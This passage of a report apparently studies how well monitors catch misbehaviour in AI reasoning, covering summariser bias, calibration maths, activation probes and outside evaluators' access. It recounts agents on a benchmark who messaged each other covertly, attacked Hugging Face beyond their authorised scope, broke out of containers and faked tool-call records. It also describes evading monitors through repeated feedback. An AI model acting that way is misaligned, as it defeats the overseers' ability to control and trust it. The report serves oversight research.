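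A hundred bad runs would distinguish a catch rate of 59% from one of 95%, but detecting a five-point difference would take several hundred. The test should include strong and weak monitors and both short and long reasoning. The provider would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the summariser.

Only the provider, or an evaluator with its permission, can run this test on a closed model. Anyone can run a version of it on an open-weight model by writing their own summariser. That would show how often ordinary summarising removes signs of misbehaviour, though a commercial summariser could do better or worse.

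## Building one monitor for models that show different amounts

A company choosing between models might compare how much they cheat by giving them all the same tasks, running one monitor over the transcripts with one threshold, and comparing how often it flags each model. If some transcripts contain raw reasoning and others only a summary, the monitor will probably miss more misbehaviour in the summarised ones, making the models that show less look better than they are.

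### What a shared threshold hides

Suppose model A shows its raw reasoning and model B shows only a summary. Each misbehaves in 1% of 10,000 runs, and the monitor flags 5% of honest runs from either model. As in the earlier invented example, the monitor catches 95% of A's bad runs but only 59% of B's, because B's summaries often leave out the passage that reveals the misbehaviour.

| | Model A | Model B |
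|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 95 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Honest runs flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| All runs flagged | 590 | 554 |
| Flag rate | 5.90% | 5.54% |

B has a lower flag rate than A, although the two models behave equally well. B could misbehave in 1.6% of its runs and still be flagged slightly less often.

The error is easy to correct if the evaluator knows how well the monitor works on each model. Let $\pi$ be the true rate of misbehaviour and $q$ the flag rate. Flags come from bad runs that the monitor catches and honest runs that it flags by mistake, so

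$$q = \pi \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For model A this is (5.90% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), which is 1%. For model B it is (5.54% − 5%) / (59% − 5%), also 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

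The example assumes that the monitor has the same false positive rate on both models, which favours the shared threshold. In practice, one threshold can produce different false positive rates, which is why METR set its thresholds separately for each pairing of monitor and agent. Suppose B's summaries leave out innocent thoughts about cheating, so its real false positive rate is 4%. An evaluator who assumes 5% will calculate that B misbehaves in −0.8% of its runs. If the real rate is 6%, the same assumption gives 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate of misbehaviour. When misbehaviour is rare, a one-point error in the assumed false positive rate distorts the estimate more than a large error in the assumed share of bad runs caught.

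### Where the error rates come from

To find the two error rates, the evaluator needs labelled cases, meaning runs whose outcome someone has established without the monitor. Each combination of model and access level needs its own labelled cases, because a monitor that works well on one model may work badly on another.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) measured how large the differences can be. They gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant detail that pushed the model away from its usual choice. In one version, the user told the model to act on the detail and conceal doing so. A monitor based on GPT-5, which was given the exact detail to look for, detected the influence in 62% of the cases where a model switched. The rate ranged from 23% to 86% across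 models.

The labelled cases also have to resemble the behaviour the evaluator cares about. When the detail was only a passing remark, with no instruction to hide anything, models still switched, but the monitor's average detection rate fell to 16%. Models told to conceal something often mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, and models without one had less to mention. But in a different task, where a remark changed which software library a model used, the monitor detected 93% of the switches.

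Most tests of monitors use models instructed to misbehave, so they may overstate the detection rate in ordinary use. Suppose an evaluator calibrates with the 62% detection rate but the real rate is 16%. If 1% of runs are bad and the false positive rate is 5%, the corrected estimate of bad runs is about 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

A customer's instructions can also change the detection rate. Duzan and Cooper Stickland added a harmless-sounding system prompt that told the models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing. The models switched almost as often as before, but the monitor now detected only 5% of the switches overall, and between 2% and 7% for each model. If the false positive rate were also 5%, the denominator in the correction would be zero, and the flags would contain no information about how often the model misbehaves.

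Calibration takes a lot of data, mostly from honest runs. With 200 known bad runs and 10,000 known honest runs for each model, the 95% range for the estimated rate is about 0.3% to 1.7% for model A and 0% to 2.1% for model B. People can narrow these ranges by reviewing the flags. If reviewers confirm 59 of B's 554 flags, dividing by the detection rate of 59% gives an estimate of 100 bad runs, and the range for the rate narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. But reviewers need enough evidence to recognise a bad run, and a summary may not provide it.

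### Using only what every model shows

An evaluator can give the monitor the same kinds of evidence for every model by showing it only tool calls, their results and final outputs. The customer has all of these, even with a closed model. Progress notes are a borderline case, but the evaluator should probably remove them from the transcripts because only some models write them.

Withholding the reasoning from the monitor lowered the detection rate from 95% to 60% for OpenAI's coding agent and from 80% to 52% for GPT-5 in METR's test. The drop is likely to be largest for sandbagging.

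For some behaviours, a monitor can be just as accurate without the reasoning. Li and colleagues gave an open-weight model questions with a misleading hint attributed to a professor. A GPT-5.4 monitor that could read the raw reasoning correctly classified all 22 test cases by whether the hint had influenced the answer. So did a simple rule based only on the final answer, since every influenced answer matched the hint and every other answer was correct. Both methods relied on knowing the right answer, which evaluators of real work often don't have.

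Even when a monitor sees the same kind of information from every model, it may still detect misbehaviour at different rates. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor through its actions alone. One agent may edit a test openly, while another makes the same edit through a script that looks like routine maintenance. Comparing models on actions alone removes the effect of the summariser, but that comparison also needs calibration.

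### Adding reasoning where it is available

Ignoring reasoning that a model shows wastes evidence. An evaluator could run the action-only monitor on every model as a common baseline, run a second check with whatever reasoning is available, and report the results separately for each access level.

Results from different access levels are hard to compare, however, because most open-weight models will be in the raw-reasoning group and most leading closed models in the summary group. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the models or from their access levels. METR had this problem when reasoning helped its monitors more with GPT-5 than with Claude. An evaluator can partly separate the two by testing each open-weight model with its raw reasoning, with a summary of it, and with neither, because differences within one model come from access alone.

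The evaluator also has to avoid penalising models for showing more. Suppose each check has a false positive rate of 5%, and the evaluator flags a run if either check is positive. If the checks' errors are independent, it will flag 9.75% of honest runs from a model that shows its reasoning, compared with 5% from a model that shows none. The combined check therefore needs stricter thresholds for flagging a run.

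More reasoning doesn't always improve detection, either. Brodsky's Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) covers research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. This fits the AISI simulation in which adding the full reasoning raised the share of missed violations from 19% to 51%. At those miss rates, if the misbehaviour rate were 1% and the false positive rate 5%, the monitor would flag 5.76% of cases without the reasoning and 5.44% with it. The model that shows more reasoning would look better behaved, the reverse of the earlier example, so an evaluator can't assume which model the bias favours.

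The jury in Li and colleagues' study of security flaws did badly even though it had the evidence it needed. Across three models, a human reviewer considered 34 analyses incorrect, but the jury called only 4 of them incorrect and most of the rest "partially correct". When the researchers required it to quote evidence from the code, it became too strict and accepted almost no analysis as correct. An independent expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the first reviewer, so the evidence was usable. However, the jury was judging the quality of analyses, and a monitor might do better at recognising a plan to cheat.

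The choice of monitor can also favour some models, as OpenAI's monitors may have favoured OpenAI's own. One remedy is to use a panel of monitors from several companies. Li and colleagues tried a panel of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which was 71% accurate at judging whether DeepSeek-14B's analyses were correct, compared with 66% for the all-OpenAI panel. But Google's model returned usable votes on only 15 of the 59 cases, so most verdicts came from the other two models alone.

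### Running the monitor inside the provider

A provider could run an agreed monitor over the raw reasoning on its own servers and send the customer only a score or a flag. Rivals couldn't learn much from either, so this largely answers the distillation objection.

Comparing companies would require every provider to run the same monitor. OpenAI is unlikely to send its models' reasoning to an Anthropic monitor, or the other way round, but both could run identical copies of an open-weight one. The monitor would also need to handle many kinds of misbehaviour. *OwlSight* (2026) describes an approach that might help, in which a general-purpose monitor receives a reasoning trace and a description of what to look for, so its verdict on the same trace can change with the description. The training examples cover outside influences on the reasoning as well as the model's own methods and criteria. However,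 some of the labels come from reading the trace itself, so a monitor can't learn from them to detect an influence that the trace leaves out.

The main drawback is that outsiders would have to trust the provider to run the agreed version of the monitor, at the agreed threshold, on all the runs. They could check part of this by submitting coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, then counting how many of the successful runs the monitor flags. This would measure the detection rate without anyone outside reading the reasoning. It would work only for misbehaviour that the outcome proves, and only if the provider didn't recognise the test tasks and treat them differently.

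If a provider returns a verdict on every run, a customer could also use those verdicts to work out how to evade the monitor. Repeated feedback helped Claude Mythos Preview get past a monitor in Anthropic's rewriting test. Providers could reduce this risk by publishing flag rates for batches of runs instead, but customers could then no longer use the flags to stop a particular agent.

No published study seems to have measured how well such an exported verdict works. The closest figure is OpenAI's 95% detection rate for two known cheats by its own coding agent.

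### Extrapolating from open-weight models

Studying open-weight models is probably the easiest way to learn how summaries affect a monitor. Researchers can read all the reasoning, edit it, summarise it in different ways and publish everything for others to check, without negotiating with providers. They can then apply the results to closed models.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) concludes that frontier models differ mainly in how much of their reasoning they write out, not in which reasoning operations they perform. A monitor's detection rate on an open-weight model that writes out most of its reasoning could therefore be much higher than its rate on a closed model that writes out little.

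Detection rates can differ widely even between models that show their raw reasoning. In one of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests, the worked examples in the prompt all had their correct answers in the same position. Models picked up the pattern, and the monitor had to notice this from their reasoning on hard exam questions. It detected 75% of the answers changed by the pattern for Grok 3 Mini, but an average of 5% for the other six models. Three of those six, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b, also showed their raw reasoning.

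*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave small models reasoning that had led a stronger model to a wrong answer. The small models were more likely to reach the right answer if the reasoning came from a model whose work they generally found easy to continue. If a weak monitor also finds some models easier to follow, a detection rate measured on one model won't hold for the others.

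Past trends in CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its chain of thought, can be a poor guide to later models. In the two families of open-weight models that OpenAI compared, larger models were more controllable, but the gains shrank as size increased. Someone extrapolating from that result in March 2026 would hardly have expected GPT-6 Astra to follow 60.9% of such instructions six months later.

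It is safer to extrapolate comparisons within a model to other models than to extrapolate absolute rates. If summarising the reasoning lowers the detection rate by a similar amount in ten different open-weight models, it probably lowers it for a closed model too. A detection rate of 80% in those ten models would be a much less reliable guide to the closed model's rate.

### How published comparisons obtained the reasoning

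Studies that compare models from several companies face all these problems, and they have handled them differently.

| Study | Reasoning from other companies' models | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Only models that showed their full reasoning | Like with like, but few closed models |
| OpenAI's CoT-Control | Not explained in OpenAI's announcement | Unclear |
| METR's 2026 monitor test | Raw for GPT-5, summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | METR names the summaries as a possible cause of the difference |
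| Duzan and Cooper Stickland | Raw for four models, summaries for three Claude 4.5 models | Both kinds in the same charts, with the difference stated |

None of these studies is known to have presented summaries as raw reasoning. The study of logic problems described earlier came closer when it judged GPT-5.5's reasoning unfaithful based only on summaries.

CoT-Control scores depend heavily on whether the test is run on raw reasoning or a summary, because a summariser can change the details being scored. If a model follows an instruction to reason only in lowercase, but the provider's summariser restores normal capitals, the model would appear to have failed. A model that uses a word it was told to avoid would appear to have succeeded if the summary left the word out, as it might.

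This presumably didn't affect OpenAI's own models or open-weight ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its raw reasoning, so a summariser is unlikely to explain its score, which The Decoder reported as the highest. The scores for the other closed models among the 13 are hard to interpret without knowing what text OpenAI used.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland defend their use of summaries by saying that any production monitor of the Claude models would receive the same summaries. This is true of a customer's monitor but not of Anthropic's own, which can have access to the raw text. Their figures for Claude are best understood as measuring the model and the summariser together.

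One of their results suggests that summaries keep long, necessary reasoning fairly well. They replaced the passing remark about an airline or a product with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so a model had to connect several facts before they could influence its choice. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 6% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the monitor read only summaries of their reasoning. For Grok 3 Mini, whose raw reasoning the monitor could read, detection rose only from 31% to 33%.

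The low starting figure for the two Claude models could mean that they didn't write about the remark or that the summariser dropped it. The researchers had to give these two models chains of 15 links to make written reasoning necessary, while 6 were enough for the others. If stronger models can follow longer chains without writing anything, a test designed for weaker models will overestimate how much the stronger ones reveal.

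### Reading activations instead of text

All these designs depend on text, which is no help if a model does part of its reasoning without writing. Another source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it works. An activation probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a behaviour from them. In its simplest form it calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

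where $h$ is a vector of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe doesn't need the model to admit anything, as long as the behaviour leaves a recognisable pattern in $h$.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested probes on small models that reason in writing, in hidden vectors, or not at all. They gave the models maths problems and common-sense questions, with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". The probes had to detect when the hint had changed the answer. All the hints were correct. With a wrong hint, a monitor could usually detect from the answer alone that the model had followed it.

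The researchers compared the probes with language models they had trained to classify the text. The table gives scores on datasets that the monitors weren't trained on. A score is the probability that the monitor gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the model relied on the hint than to one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the model reasons | What the text monitor reads | Text monitor, maths | Probe, maths | Text monitor, questions | Probe, questions |
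|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | Reasoning and answer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Not at all | Answer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| In hidden vectors (CODI) | Answer | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| In hidden vectors (SIM-CoT) | Answer | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The probes did better than the text monitors in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the SIM-CoT model on common-sense questions, where the probe performed close to chance. The same probe had done much better on familiar data, so a probe that does well on such data may still fail on a new kind of task.

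Written reasoning helped with monitoring on the maths questions because it often contradicted the answer. The model would calculate one number and then give the number in the hint. This happened in 79% of the cases where the hint changed the answer and in 4% of the others. On the common-sense questions, the model could usually find a plausible argument for the hinted answer, and similar mismatches appeared in 26% of the cases where the hint changed the answer and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

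They also tried two methods of turning the hidden vectors back into text. The logit lens passes a vector through the part of the network that normally chooses words. The decoder is a separate model that SIM-CoT's developers trained to reconstruct a written reasoning step from each vector. On maths problems, the logit lens recovered enough for a text monitor to do about as well as it did with written reasoning. The decoder brought no improvement, and on the common-sense questions it produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector.

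Ferreira and colleagues conclude that detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. That is encouraging for models that write little, but the evidence comes from a model with about one billion parameters, one kind of hint, and training that deliberately taught hint use. It doesn't show that a probe could detect a plan for sabotage inside a frontier model.

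Other work gives some support for probes on larger or less cooperative models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared probes with a text monitor that could read the full reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues cite the study as evidence that activations can reveal a hint's influence even when the text doesn't mention it. The text monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small model, so a stronger monitor might have narrowed the gap with the probes. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that probes kept a high detection rate on its obfuscating models. An evaluator would also need a probe's false positive rate to measure how often a model misbehaves.

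A probe may sometimes detect only information that is already in the text. Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether a model's analysis contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on the same scale as the table. But classifiers given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have learned nothing that a text monitor couldn't. Training could also teach a model to evade probes, as it can with text monitors.

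For outsiders, the larger obstacle is access, because probes need a model's activations and closed providers don't return them. Researchers can use probes at scale on open-weight models. For example, Goodfire's *reasoning theater* used them on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to track which answer each model was heading towards as it reasoned. The study also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately, which customers of closed models generally can't do either.

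A probe trained on one model also can't simply be reused on another, because each network represents information differently. Only the provider could train and run a probe for a closed model. It could then export the probe's score as it would a text monitor's verdict, but this would raise the same problem of trust.

### What a cross-model result should state

Li and colleagues propose that every claim about monitoring come with a short statement of what the evidence supports. Researchers would name the property they claim to have measured, the kind of text or internal data they examined, and each step connecting the evidence to the conclusion, marking each step as supported, unsupported or merely assumed. In their example, a university could use a monitor to flag answers swayed by a false appeal to authority, at least on cases like those tested. But it couldn't show students the reasoning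 as a true account of how the model reached its answer, because nobody had established that the account was true.

A report comparing providers should first state the access level, which determines what the monitor could have caught. If the monitor read summaries, the report should also identify the summariser's version. Providers rarely publish one, so researchers may have to record the exact model, summary setting and service they used instead. The report should include the date, because a provider can change its summariser without notice. For the same reason, the calibration runs should come from the same period as the runs being compared.

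The report should also give the detection rate on known cases and the false positive rate, separately for each model. It should explain how those cases arose, because a model told to cheat may be easier to catch than one that cheats without being told to. It should state the monitor's version and inputs, because a summary's value can depend on the reader, as Algaba and colleagues found in a study cited by Yeadon and colleagues. Finally, it should say how many runs had no readable reasoning and how many the monitor failed to judge.

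For the two invented models, a report might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Access level | Raw reasoning | Provider's summary |
| Summariser | None | Version unpublished; most detailed setting |
| Dates of all runs | 2–6 November 2026 | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Runs with no readable reasoning | 0% | 12% |
| Detection rate on 200 known bad runs | 95% | 59% |
| False positive rate on 10,000 known honest runs | 5% | 5% |
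| Flag rate | 5.90% | 5.54% |
| Estimated rate of misbehaviour, with 95% range | 1% (0.3% to 1.7%) | 1% (0% to 2.1%) |

The full table gives no reason to prefer either model and shows that the estimate for model B is less certain. But a customer who saw only the flag rates would choose B.

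## Who outside the company can read the raw reasoning

Developers have agreed to show a few outsiders the raw reasoning instead of summaries. These outsiders may see it through a special version of the API, in the company's offices, or as excerpts in someone else's report. In each case, the developer sets conditions that affect what the outsiders can conclude and publish.

### Access for a particular test

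For its 2026 test of monitors, METR used a special version of GPT-5 that returned its reasoning. OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI models to monitor those transcripts, and METR agreed. METR therefore couldn't test whether a Claude monitor would have caught more from the same reasoning, and the 80% catch rate with raw reasoning applies only to OpenAI's monitors.

Other outsiders review a company's documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages that were left out of the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. Reviewers who have only documents can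 check the company's argument, but if the company says it searched the model's transcripts and found no sabotage, they can't repeat the search.

METR has also tested the companies' own monitoring systems by attacking them. One of its staff spent three weeks on Anthropic's in early 2026, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's later that year. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

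AISI tests models before release, and Taylor and colleagues used that testing to track how monitorability was changing. AISI must have seen the models' reasoning in some form, because it measured how well the models kept specified content out of it. Whether AISI saw the raw reasoning or a summary matters, because summaries can distort controllability scores.

Evaluators may need more than the raw text. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that a model can suspect it is being tested, and behave better as a result, without writing the suspicion down. Apollo asked for white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal activity and change it to see how the behaviour responds. It says this has been done with Claude Mythos Preview. It warns that without such access, governments may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about the risk of losing control of a model.

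### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed outside reading of a closed model's reasoning followed the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents, including how an agent's reasoning changed during the incident and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A day after publishing the proposal, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, starting with a two-day visit.

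Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets couldn't be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another as directory names on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

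Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags.

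### What the investigators saw

On their first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted in their drafts what they couldn't conclude from this set, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's location. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning and many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the message board.

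The larger set changed their understanding of the incident. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others.

The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

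### What the reasoning added

The tool calls and messages alone showed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face and how they had divided the work. The reasoning showed what they knew when they joined. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

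An agent that misunderstands its instructions can send exactly the same commands as one that knowingly ignores them. Clearer instructions might fix the misunderstanding but would do little to stop an agent from knowingly ignoring them. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, although they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

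The reasoning also revealed why agents joined. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. An AI classifier produced these counts, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

The reasoning revealed thoughts that agents never acted on, which a monitor that saw only actions would have missed. One agent recognised that another was uploading malicious data to Hugging Face and decided not to get involved. From its actions alone, it would have looked as if it hadn't noticed the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

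The record of actions was also less reliable than usual, because the agents had learned to falsify it. They could break out of their containers, the isolated environments they ran in, and make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

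The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, the agents may have learned to disregard the chance that graders would read it. If that's right, this policy helped here. A monitor that saw only the agents' actions would have had to rely on the part of the record that they were learning to fake.

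### How far the findings can be trusted

The investigators estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, often because a container had reset, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI assured the investigators that it hadn't redacted the transcripts. They saw no sign of redaction but couldn't rule it out.

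A bigger problem was that three people couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts of this length in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under the label "CI diagnostics", which made it look like routine maintenance. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

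Wijk and colleagues had so much text to read that they relied on summaries for much of what they learned, though they could check the original whenever something looked odd. They didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the transcripts, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had, so people with access to raw reasoning still need a trustworthy monitor.

OpenAI and METR had also agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation did cover much of what METR had proposed to examine about the agents' behaviour.

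### What reached the public

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property. The investigators therefore paraphrased others and marked the words they were unsure how to interpret. OpenAI also removed some background on how the research model was trained and used.

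The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could say so publicly, which gives readers some protection. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions.

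Where the public report paraphrases a passage, its readers are in much the same position as customers who see a reasoning summary, except that the people who wrote the paraphrases don't work for the developer. Another 70 short passages probably wouldn't have helped a rival much with distillation, which normally takes a great many examples. OpenAI may have worried more that the passages would reveal something about how it trains its models.

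### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

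In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block METR's publications and can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

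Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. Those in its middle tier can publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more details of Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week project. The table compares these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

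| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | Does this include raw reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can | Probably, given how broad the access is |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Code, datasets, intermediate versions of models, and reinforcement-learning results | Yes, "available reasoning traces" |
| METR at OpenAI | Records of training and test runs, intermediate versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Probably, since such records normally contain it |
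| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models in training | Unclear, and less important for this work |

Apollo's project is the most relevant to monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them. One of their four questions is whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. To answer it, they would need cases where a model hid its reasoning and cases where it didn't, so the word "available" could be an important restriction.

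OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a published conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and which questions it couldn't assess.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise, which also included "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can't publish what it learns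 from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An evaluator with access to transcripts may still need to talk to staff to learn which transcripts exist. The Hugging Face investigators started with a set that OpenAI had chosen, and talking to OpenAI's researchers helped them understand how the company had put it together.

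In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with independent assessors. Balesni and Korbak led the 2025 position paper on monitorability.

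### What the law requires

European rules come closest to giving outsiders a right to see raw reasoning. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market and to its "chains-of-thought", if available. They don't have to do this for a model as safe as one already assessed.

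This provision specifies the right material but gives the company a lot of discretion. The company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the Code doesn't specify whether a summary counts as a chain of thought. Elsewhere in the Code, companies are expected to give evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't explain what that means in practice.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine a company that refuses. The Act doesn't mention reasoning traces. An ordinary API would return only a summary for most closed models, but "further appropriate technical means"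 seems broad enough to cover the raw text.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), gives outsiders much less. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a model. As passed, it does not require outside audits or mention reasoning traces. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

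A lawsuit could give outsiders more access to the raw reasoning than the transparency law does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to produce transcripts of those incidents. A company that expects this might keep fewer transcripts, and it would be as tempted to train on the reasoning as it would be under public disclosure.

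### Relying on a few readers

Confidential access largely avoids the two main objections to publishing raw reasoning, which are distillation and public pressure on training. It also lets evaluators examine far more reasoning than a company would publish. For example, 30 quotations would not have been enough to work out the agents' motives in the Hugging Face attack.

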